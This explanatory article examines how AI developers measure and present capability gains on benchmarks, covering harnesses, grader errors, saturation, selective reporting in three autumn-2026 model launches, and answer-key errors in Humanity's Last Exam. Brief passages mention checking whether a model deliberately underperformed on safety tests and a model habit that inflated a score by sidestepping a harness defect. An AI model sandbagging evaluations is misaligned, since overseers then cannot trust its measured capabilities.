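# Evaluating capability gains in frontier AI models: specialist reasoning and long autonomous tasks

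## What counts as a capability gain

Several times a year, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new versions of the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. With each release, the company publishes test scores, usually beside those of its previous model and competitors' models. The scores support two claims in particular: that the new model reasons better in expert fields such as physics, medicine or law, and that it can do longer tasks without help. Both claims mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

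### From a task to a published number

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 82% on a coding benchmark and that its old one scored 80%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Say this one has 500 tasks, each consisting of a real program with a fault, a user's complaint about the fault, and an instruction to repair it.

A language model cannot repair a program by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. The tester therefore puts a harness (also called a scaffold) around it, which is software that supplies tools, instructions and limits. The harness passes the complaint to the model. The model answers with a command, such as one to open a file, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. A model that works in steps with tools is an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI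 agents*, a guide for engineers, warns that every test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

The grader is whatever decides whether the output is right. In the invented case, it is a set of automatic tests that check whether the fault is gone and everything that worked before still works. Other benchmarks use an answer key, a human expert, or a second model that marks the output against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The new model in the invented case repaired 410 programs and the old one repaired 400, so the announced gain is ten programs, a difference that luck alone could produce.

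Neither percentage means much unless we know roughly how hard the tasks are. A human baseline, which is the score or working time of people on the same tasks, helps show this. A score of 82% is remarkable if experienced programmers score 60%, but not if they score 99%.

Every link in this chain can change the final score while the model stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found this on SWE-bench Verified, a real test much like the invented one. Changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The number of tasks can also vary. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems when it tested two of its models, because of trouble with the infrastructure. The computer can affect the score too. Anthropic found that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can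 end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Graders cause some of the largest errors in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

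### Gains and their look-alikes

A capability gain is a better result on the same tasks under comparable conditions. Comparable conditions are not always identical. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from nine governments and the European Union, issued through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guidance, the scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do. Epoch AI describes the same choice for harnesses. Using one standard harness makes models easier to compare, while using each company's own product shows more of what its model can achieve.

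More compute or better tools can raise a score without any change in the model. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long office and computer jobs. It ran two Claude models with and without a tool that lets the agent take several actions at once. The share of jobs each finished was as follows.

| Model | One action per step | Several actions per step |
|---|---|---|
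| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 20.6% |

Opus 4.8 with the tool scored 6.7 points higher than Opus 4.7 without it, but this comparison overstates the model's improvement because the tool alone adds 4.3 points to Opus 4.7's score. When both models had the tool, Opus 4.8 scored 2.4 points higher but cost about $72 a job, compared with about $34 for Opus 4.7. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since with 108 jobs a point is roughly one job. Whether a buyer should call the difference a gain depends on whether the buyer is paying for the extra computing. Evaluations of the model should report the cost alongside the score.

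A score can also rise because a model fits one test better. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that habitually capped the number of rows its database queries returned. This harmless habit happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. When an Anthropic engineer repaired the defect, much of the apparent improvement disappeared, since it had little to do with skill at databases.

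Cases like this are why a score and a capability need separate names. The score is a result on particular tasks, and the capability is the wider ability that people infer from it. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers often report the two as if they were synonymous. Inferring a capability from a score requires evidence that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which is called "construct validity".

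A model can improve on a benchmark without becoming much more useful to an employer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. Workplace tasks overlap with other tasks, depend on other people, and have goals that change partway through. A model can also become more useful in ways that a test misses. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's own tests consisted of single requests and the improvement was in longer, more complex work.

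### Hard problems and long jobs

Specialist reasoning means solving a problem that needs expert training. For example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. In one, the solver must find the "Page time", a turning point in how information escapes from a black hole, for a kind of black hole in four dimensions. A published paper had solved the five-dimensional version. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and solve the new ones numerically, taking special care at the end points, where the equations are difficult to handle. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

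GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved this problem and 48 of the others at an average cost of under $3 each. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Their error is typical of failures in this kind of work, where only the physics is wrong.

Long-horizon agentic work means carrying out many dependent steps without human help, though no single step has to be hard. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, looks up receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, copies the employee's details from an earlier claim, and fills in an old-fashioned web form. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should claim. At one point the documents conflict, and the agent has to ask the user which is right. The median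 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task.

Simple arithmetic suggests that length alone makes a task harder. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each of 318 steps right, and any error ruined the job, it would complete only about 4% of jobs. Real agents can notice a mistake and undo it, but they seldom do. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent that has just taken a correct step gets the next one wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time when operating a computer. After a wrong step, the rates are 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that increase may only reflect hard tasks, where errors would cluster anyway. Still, it fits the results of OSWorld 2.0, where the best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but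 finished only 20.6% of the jobs. The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work.

Newer models do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per job. This is probably a partial-credit score, which would make it comparable to the 54.8% rather than the 20.6%. The same model solves 98% of a set of physics problems, well above its score on office work. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, so human performance is a more informative comparison. Two people completed each office job from start to finish before it entered the benchmark, while Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could even attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems.

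The two abilities overlap. The physics agents also searched the literature and wrote programs, and they had up to eight hours for most problems. But a developer's reported progress on one ability does not demonstrate progress on the other.

### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU, a broad exam in subjects from astronomy to law, became saturated within five years. Lee reports that the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%, and by 2025 the leading models were so close that their ranking could have been chance. Companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. Even before that, the scores had become misleading, because only the hardest questions were left and a large improvement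 in a model raised its score by only a point or two.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They divided the score gap between the first and fifth best models on a benchmark by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders' scores converge. With a threshold of 0.7, 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. The index labels benchmarks saturated fairly readily because it deliberately treats large ones as if they were much smaller. A 500-question test with scores around 80% would count as saturated if its top five models were within about seven points of each other. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation holds up fairly well under other assumptions, but the exact share of saturated benchmarks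 deserves little weight.

The replacement tests are not lasting long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. Tests at that level can no longer show improvement, so developers and researchers have to write harder ones every year or two. This makes long-term progress hard to track, since 45% on a new test may represent more ability than 90% on an old one. Harder tests are also becoming more difficult to write. Staff at Epoch AI recall that it used to be easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero.

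Saturation is not always a defect. If the test was sound, it may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

### Who relies on the scores, and how outsiders check them

Forecasters extrapolate from past scores. The best-known series comes from the research group METR, which estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. Lee calculated in April 2026 that if this length kept doubling every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. Other forecasters use indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If part of a past rise came from better harnesses, forecasters who extend the trend are also assuming that harnesses will keep improving.

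Buyers have a more practical reason to use evaluations, since few companies can test every model on their own work before choosing one. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators need to know what a model can do before they can judge what harm it might cause, so the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety evaluations to be valid and reproducible. NIST said in early 2026 that consistent practices to support validity and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge".

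Outsiders have three ways to check a developer's claim. Anyone can read a public benchmark's tasks and look for faults. Chandra and colleagues, for example, have put all 50 physics problems online and invite others to rerun them, since they had the resources for only one full run per agent in each setting. In third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer tests the model, perhaps on tasks the developer has never seen. Replication means obtaining a reported result again by independently running the same test or an equivalent one.

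Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it examined. But the commonly used version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so the comparison could easily have missed an exaggeration of two or three points, and the models in the invented announcement are only two points apart.

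## How developers present their results

Most of these scores first appear in a launch announcement, a web page that both reports test results and advertises the model. The three leading developers each published one in the autumn of 2026: Google for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Each company chose its own tests, rival models and settings, and the usefulness of its comparison depends on those choices.

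### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of 14 tests. Two cover software engineering, and the rest include business workflows, scientific research, cybersecurity, protein design, office work and robotics. Anthropic also advertises a new high in finance, but no row in the table is labelled finance. The table compares Fable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI replaced eight days later, and Gemini 4 Carbon, from the same family as Argon. Fable beats both wherever they have a score, except on AutomationBench, the business test, where Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 51.4%.

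In the column headed "Fable 5.2", the scores on both cybersecurity tests and the protein-design test belong to Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic labels these cells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When a subscriber asks Fable about biology or cybersecurity, the safeguards often pass the question to a less capable model. The 85.1% on protein design is therefore good evidence of the model's ability but a poor guide to the results a subscriber will get.

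The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Most scores are for each model's highest setting, and here too the table marks the exceptions. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable ran at "Xhigh" and Carbon at "medium". The page gives no reason for using medium. Carbon may have scored best at that setting, or Anthropic may have had no other result for it.

According to one footnote, the companies' scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, and Mythos's 15-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber could partly reflect easier tasks. According to another footnote, Anthropic itself ran RoboDojo Sim, the robotics test, where Fable has its largest lead over a rival, 64.9% to 29.8%. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, scored only 27.6% on it, so the test does not simply favour Claude models.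 Two rows state whether the models had tools. The harnesses and the number of attempts are only in a separate document, the system card.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises that its flagship and a cheaper model will produce better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the main results. OpenAI used Agents' Last Exam for multistep professional work, Harvey LAB-AA for law, FrontierCode 2.0 for coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index for science. The headline results are mostly differences and ratios. For example, Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost.

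A reported gain is hard to check without the baseline score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra has two published scores on that test: 64.6% in OpenAI's September announcement and 68.1% in Anthropic's November table. Adding nine points gives either 73.6% or 77.1%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high only if its gain was measured from 68.1%. It probably was, because *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, also places GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test.

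In its comparison on Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI notes that Fable's public leaderboard score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model did the work. The effect of this depends on the size of the test. If a test had 100 tasks and a model solved half of the 91 that counted, its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 45.5% to 54.5%. That is up to 4.5 points above or below the reported 50%, nearly as much as OpenAI's 5.5-point lead.

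The tables in OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra have 40 rows, and each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level. Anthropic usually fixes the setting in advance instead. Since every run involves some luck, picking the best of several results makes a score slightly too high on average. OpenAI was stricter about attempts on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out a program's logic without its source code. The table reports the 88.0% of tasks that Astra solved on the first attempt, rather than the 99.2% it solved within four.

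Readers can also miss a very large difference in scores when the test setup is described in a footnote. According to a note in the same tables, OpenAI got GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness and two changed settings. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports 62.7% with its standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The Gemini 4 Argon table

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's Argon on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October in a post that includes a results table as an image.

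The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) audits that table. By its count, Argon leads outright in 13 of the 19 rows, ties in one and trails in five, and Google itself ran the test that produced Argon's score in ten of the 19. These numbers call for caution because the audit is machine-written and its listed judge is Claude Opus 5, made by one of the companies in the comparison. The text of Google's posts can't be used to check them because, according to the audit, it never names the rivals.

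The row count has some support from Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), which credits Argon with 14 wins out of 19. This matches the audit if the tie counts as a win. The audit also cites Mashable as finding 14 top scores in 18 results and says the two counts agree on the five rows where Argon is behind, but Mashable's figures leave only four results without a top score. The figure of ten tests run by Google comes only from the audit and is the least certain of these numbers.

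Google may have run Argon's tests itself. That would not discredit the results, since somebody has to test a model before it is public, and at the end of September only selected users had Argon. The risk is that Google tested Argon under different conditions from those used for its rivals' scores.

Argon's wins in 13 of the 19 rows of Google's table would be impressive if Google had chosen the rows without knowing the results. If the four models were equally good, each would lead about five rows. For Argon to win 13 in that case, Google would have had to run about 50 tests and leave out most of the ones Argon lost. That seems like a lot of selection, but a milder form could still have helped. Outside results suggest a smaller advantage than the table does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 on an index that combines several tests, the same score as GPT-6 Astra. On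 coding, Actu Alt Plus found that Claude Opus 5.5 still had the best average.

The choice of rivals also affected how Google presented one of its headline claims, Argon's first place on the Vals Index, an independent test of professional work. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* confirms that Argon ranked first in early October, with 68.90% against 63.13% for GPT-6 Astra. But Google's chart left out the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 67.04%, less than two points behind Argon.

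### The three side by side

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Office work, law, science, coding | Coding, business, science, cybersecurity, robotics | Coding, office work, cyber defence |
| Rivals | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Opus and Fable |
| Who ran the tests | Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam is from the public leaderboard | Anthropic ran RoboDojo Sim; the system card covers method | Google ran Argon on ten of 19 tests, by the audit's count |
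| Main obstacle to a fair comparison | Nine tasks missing from Fable's score | Different tasks for each company on CyScenarioBench | The runner-up on the Vals Index is missing |
| Cost | Cost per task, relative to rivals | Price per token | Half price at launch |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no agreed set of tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's November results overlap on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, while Google emphasized the Vals Index, which is not in Anthropic's table. Several tests appear only in the announcement of the company whose model did better on them. Anthropic reports the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work on which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, but the 40 rows of results OpenAI published in September did not include it. OpenAI's results did include Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6 Astra beat the Claude models that had scores, and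 Anthropic's November table omits that test.

When the companies report results on the same test, their figures usually agree. OpenAI's September table and Anthropic's November table share six figures for the same model on the same version of a test, and four are identical. The largest difference is on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Anthropic reports a score for OpenAI's model 3.5 points higher than OpenAI does. Selective reporting is therefore a bigger problem than false figures.

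### Claims outside the results table

A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and is often the longest document in a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) deals mainly with the danger that the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, or speed up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers similar dangers, as well as outside safety testing and elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance.

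High scores on coding tests help a company sell its model, but it may have to restrict a model that scores high on weapons tests. Readers therefore have reason to suspect too much elicitation in the results table and too little in the danger tests. Google's report at least has a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed.

Companies also build their own tests. OpenAI's September tables include internal tests of design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry. On the chemistry test, GPT-6 Astra scored 49.3% and its predecessor scored 47.4%, but no rival has a score. In all, 13 of the 40 rows have no scores for rivals. If the test is sound, such a row can show that OpenAI's models have improved, but not that they are better than other companies' models.

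Customer testimonials are weaker evidence still, because the company picks the customers. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, praised GPT-6 Astra in September for working like a discerning lawyer. In November Grupen was more specific, saying that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed more than three times as many tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, but that could mean 6% instead of 2%, or 60% instead of 20%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the reaction to the new model as mostly negative, with users finding it brilliant at hard problems but bad at understanding what they wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a survey, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at launch that the models needed to become nicer to work with.

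Developers now also advertise cost per task, which depends on how the models are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices: $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) for what the model reads and $40 for what it writes. If Astra really costs 5% as much as Fable on Agents' Last Exam, the difference must come almost entirely from how much text each model processes, which the effort setting strongly affects. A lower setting might have made Fable much cheaper with a small loss in score.

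Artificial Analysis calculated in September that Argon cost $1.99 per task at Google's promotional half price, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. At full price it would cost $3.98, about 1.2 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Argon generated more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, so the saving came entirely from the price.

### Should developers choose their own tests?

Developers have a reasonable case for using less established tests. As models improve, scores on public tests approach the maximum, so a company that used only well-established ones would often be unable to show progress. In OpenAI's September table, for example, six models from three companies all scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index the same month because the test was saturated, and gave more weight to private tests that companies can't prepare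 for.

A company can also write a new test faster than an outside group can. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen those flaws, so it built a version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit. Either way, readers learned much more from the less flattering internal results than from the perfect score.

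Another reason for developers to run their own tests is that they see how customers use their models, and public tests often miss that work. Outside testers must also decide which kinds of work count. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise Agents' Last Exam and GDPval, a test of professional tasks, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on it, while Artificial Analysis ranks the same model second to Fable 5.2.

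Developers choose which results to publish, and they have an interest in looking good. Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is even when every published number is correct. Suppose a company runs its own model and an equally good competitor on 40 tests. Its model will score higher on about 20 of them by chance. The company can then publish a table of 14 tests in which its model wins every row.

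None of the three companies went that far, since each published at least one comparison that its model lost. OpenAI's September table puts GPT-6 Astra behind three Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index, with 61.2 to the leader's 65.7. The companies were more selective in what they emphasised. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", yet its table put a Claude model ahead on three of the six coding rows, by 1.1 points or less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 was also ahead on Epoch AI's software scale, 167 to 164.

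Similarly, OpenAI promised better coding from GPT-6.2 in November, but Artificial Analysis found no improvement for Astra on its index of coding agents and a three-point drop for Sol. That index may not capture cleaner code, which OpenAI had stressed. However, Kan and colleagues also rated GPT-6.2 Astra poorly at software engineering, despite placing it first overall. Buyers have less reason to trust the announcement's claims about coding than its other claims.

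### What a claim must state

An outsider can check a claimed gain only if the developer states:

- The exact model tested, and whether its safeguards were on. Nobody can reproduce a Mythos score with a Fable subscription.
- The version and portion of the test. GPT-6 Astra has 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's table and 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1 in Anthropic's. Both figures cover only the jobs that work offline, so neither is comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 54.8% on the full set.
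- How many tasks counted, and which ones the tester left out and why.
- The effort setting, tools, harness, and limits on time or money, for the rivals as well as for the new model.
- The number of attempts, and whether the score is the first, the average or the best.
- Who ran each test, and when.
- How the grader decided what was right, including the rubric if there was one.
- Both scores and their margins of error, and not only the difference or ratio between them.
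- The prices behind any claim about cost, with discounts.
- Whether outsiders can obtain the tasks or, if the tasks are secret, which independent body holds them.
- Every test the company ran on the model, including those it left out of the announcement. Outsiders can often work out a missing setting by trial and error, but they have no way to discover an unpublished result.

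## Science and mathematics: answers that can be checked

Grading is simplest when each question has one known right answer. In many tests of scientific and mathematical reasoning, the grader compares the model's final answer with an answer key and ignores its reasoning. These tests are cheap to run and grading them takes little judgment, but the scores are only reliable if the key is right, and the best models now find mistakes in keys that experts wrote.

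### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

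Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, explains how the organisers chose the questions. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers first tested every submission on several leading models. A question that needed an exact answer passed only if all the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed.

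Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then scored the remaining questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review decided the final selection. In 2025 the organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. To identify them, they flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked the flagged questions by hand.

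The organisers held back a private set of questions as difficult as the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably memorised some of the public answers. Outsiders cannot yet make this comparison because Scale Labs publishes no scores on the private set.

### What the filter does to scores

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the test, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. They acknowledged that scores were low partly by design. An invented example shows how much such a design can lower scores.

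Suppose the organisers collect 1,000 questions, and the best current model answers 700 of them correctly. They discard those 700. The model scores about zero on the remaining 300, although its ability has not changed. A year later, a new model can answer 800 of the original 1,000, including the 700 that the old model could. The score has risen by ten points on the original collection but by 33 points on the filtered test, where the new model answers 100 of the 300 questions correctly.

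The filter therefore lowers the starting score and makes later progress look faster. HLE's 8% is a score on questions picked because models had failed them, not the share of expert knowledge that models have. Some of that 8% may be due to chance, since a model's answers vary between attempts and it sometimes gets a question right on the second try.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models, because it removes the questions that the models used for filtering tend to answer correctly. A model with equal ability but different weaknesses will do better on what remains. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out after the organisers had chosen the questions, scored 13.4% on the text-only part. It may have been better than o1 at these subjects, but it also had an advantage because the organisers had not used it to filter the questions.

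GPQA, the older set of graduate-level science questions, was built by testing questions on people to find ones that specialists could answer but skilled outsiders could not, even with unlimited access to the web. According to labindex, an unofficial guide to benchmarks, specialists scored 65%, outsiders 34%, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023. labindex also cites an estimate that faulty questions limit scores to about 95%, but one model in OpenAI's September 2026 table scored 96.0%. Either the estimate is slightly low or that model matched some wrong answers in the answer key.

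### From 8% to 74%

HLE appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). By then the figures in the original paper were long out of date. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a study of reasoning tests, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% early that year. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

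The first and last of these figures come from different conditions, because Fable 5.2 had tools and o1 did not. Tools can help a lot on a test like this by letting a model search for obscure facts and run calculations. The organisers also used search models in 2025 to find searchable questions, but those models were much weaker than today's agents, which may find answers they missed.

Scores for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, help separate the effect of tools from the effect of better models. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's own figure of 59.0% without tools. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the same model 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. Its run used an older Claude model as a fallback, which may have lowered Fable's score.

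| Score | Model | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | o1 | All questions, no tools | Phan and colleagues |
| 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 | Text-only questions | Artificial Analysis |
| 59.0% | Claude Fable 5 | No tools | Anthropic, via Labellerr |
| 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | With tools | Anthropic |

According to Anthropic's figures, about 51 of the 66 points gained since early 2025 came without tools. The last 15 points reflect both tools and a newer model, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

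On HLE, models also report their confidence in each answer. If a model is well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. In 2025 the models typically had calibration errors above 80%, which means they reported near-total confidence in answers that were almost always wrong. On the current leaderboard, the top model scores 54.8% with a calibration error of 39%, and the second scores 46.5% with a calibration error of 20%. A scientist who can't check every answer might reasonably prefer the second model.

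### Errors in the answer key

Many HLE answers are doubtful. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and some solutions would take an expert hours to check. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Phan and colleagues checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%.

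One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it is probably not a gas at room temperature. The models failed the question, but a chemist would have good grounds to dispute the answer.

The filter makes such errors more common. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps almost every faulty question while removing most sound ones. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all 3,500 of them passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review. The prizes may have made this worse by rewarding experts for questions that models got "wrong".

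These errors limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If every disputed answer were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, about ten points more than Fable 5.2. The limit is approximate because experts sometimes dispute a correct answer, and a model can match a wrong one by making the same mistake as the question's author.

The Center for AI Safety has responded with cleaned-up versions. It corrects one of them, HLE-Rolling, continually, and in September 2026 it replaced some of the easy questions with harder ones from the held-back set. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another, HLE-Diamond, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, of which 272 include an image. Half of the 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis asks the model each question once, without tools, and uses a second model to decide whether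 the answer matches the key.

When Artificial Analysis added HLE-Diamond to its index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. With 1,000 questions, chance could move that score by about three points in either direction. The score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original HLE, because the questions are different and Opus had no tools.

### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

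For their test of theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise. They did not filter out problems that models could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of the calculations physicists do. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Supervisors often set similar exercises for new graduate students.

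The answers to such problems are often formulas, which can be hard to grade because there are many ways to write the same formula. One problem concerns the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. Chandra and colleagues supplied a value for every quantity and asked for a number, which a simple program can compare with the answer key. A second model could instead judge whether two formulas for the rate are equivalent, but it might make mistakes.

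GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 problems correctly with one attempt at each, but so small a sample is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The problem it missed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. None of the five agents solved it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

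Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of those problems was right. The corrections are persuasive because the experts had no obvious reason to side with the model against their own work.

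As models improve, when a model's answer differs from the answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 6% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 40% of the problems wrong, the key is wrong in only about one in seven of the cases where the two differ. If the model gets just 2% wrong, the key is wrong in about three out of four. Testers who never recheck their keys will therefore underestimate the best models most. Chandra and colleagues found higher pass rates than some other physics benchmarks report, even though their problems looked more advanced, and they cite recent evidence that some of those benchmarks grade inaccurately.

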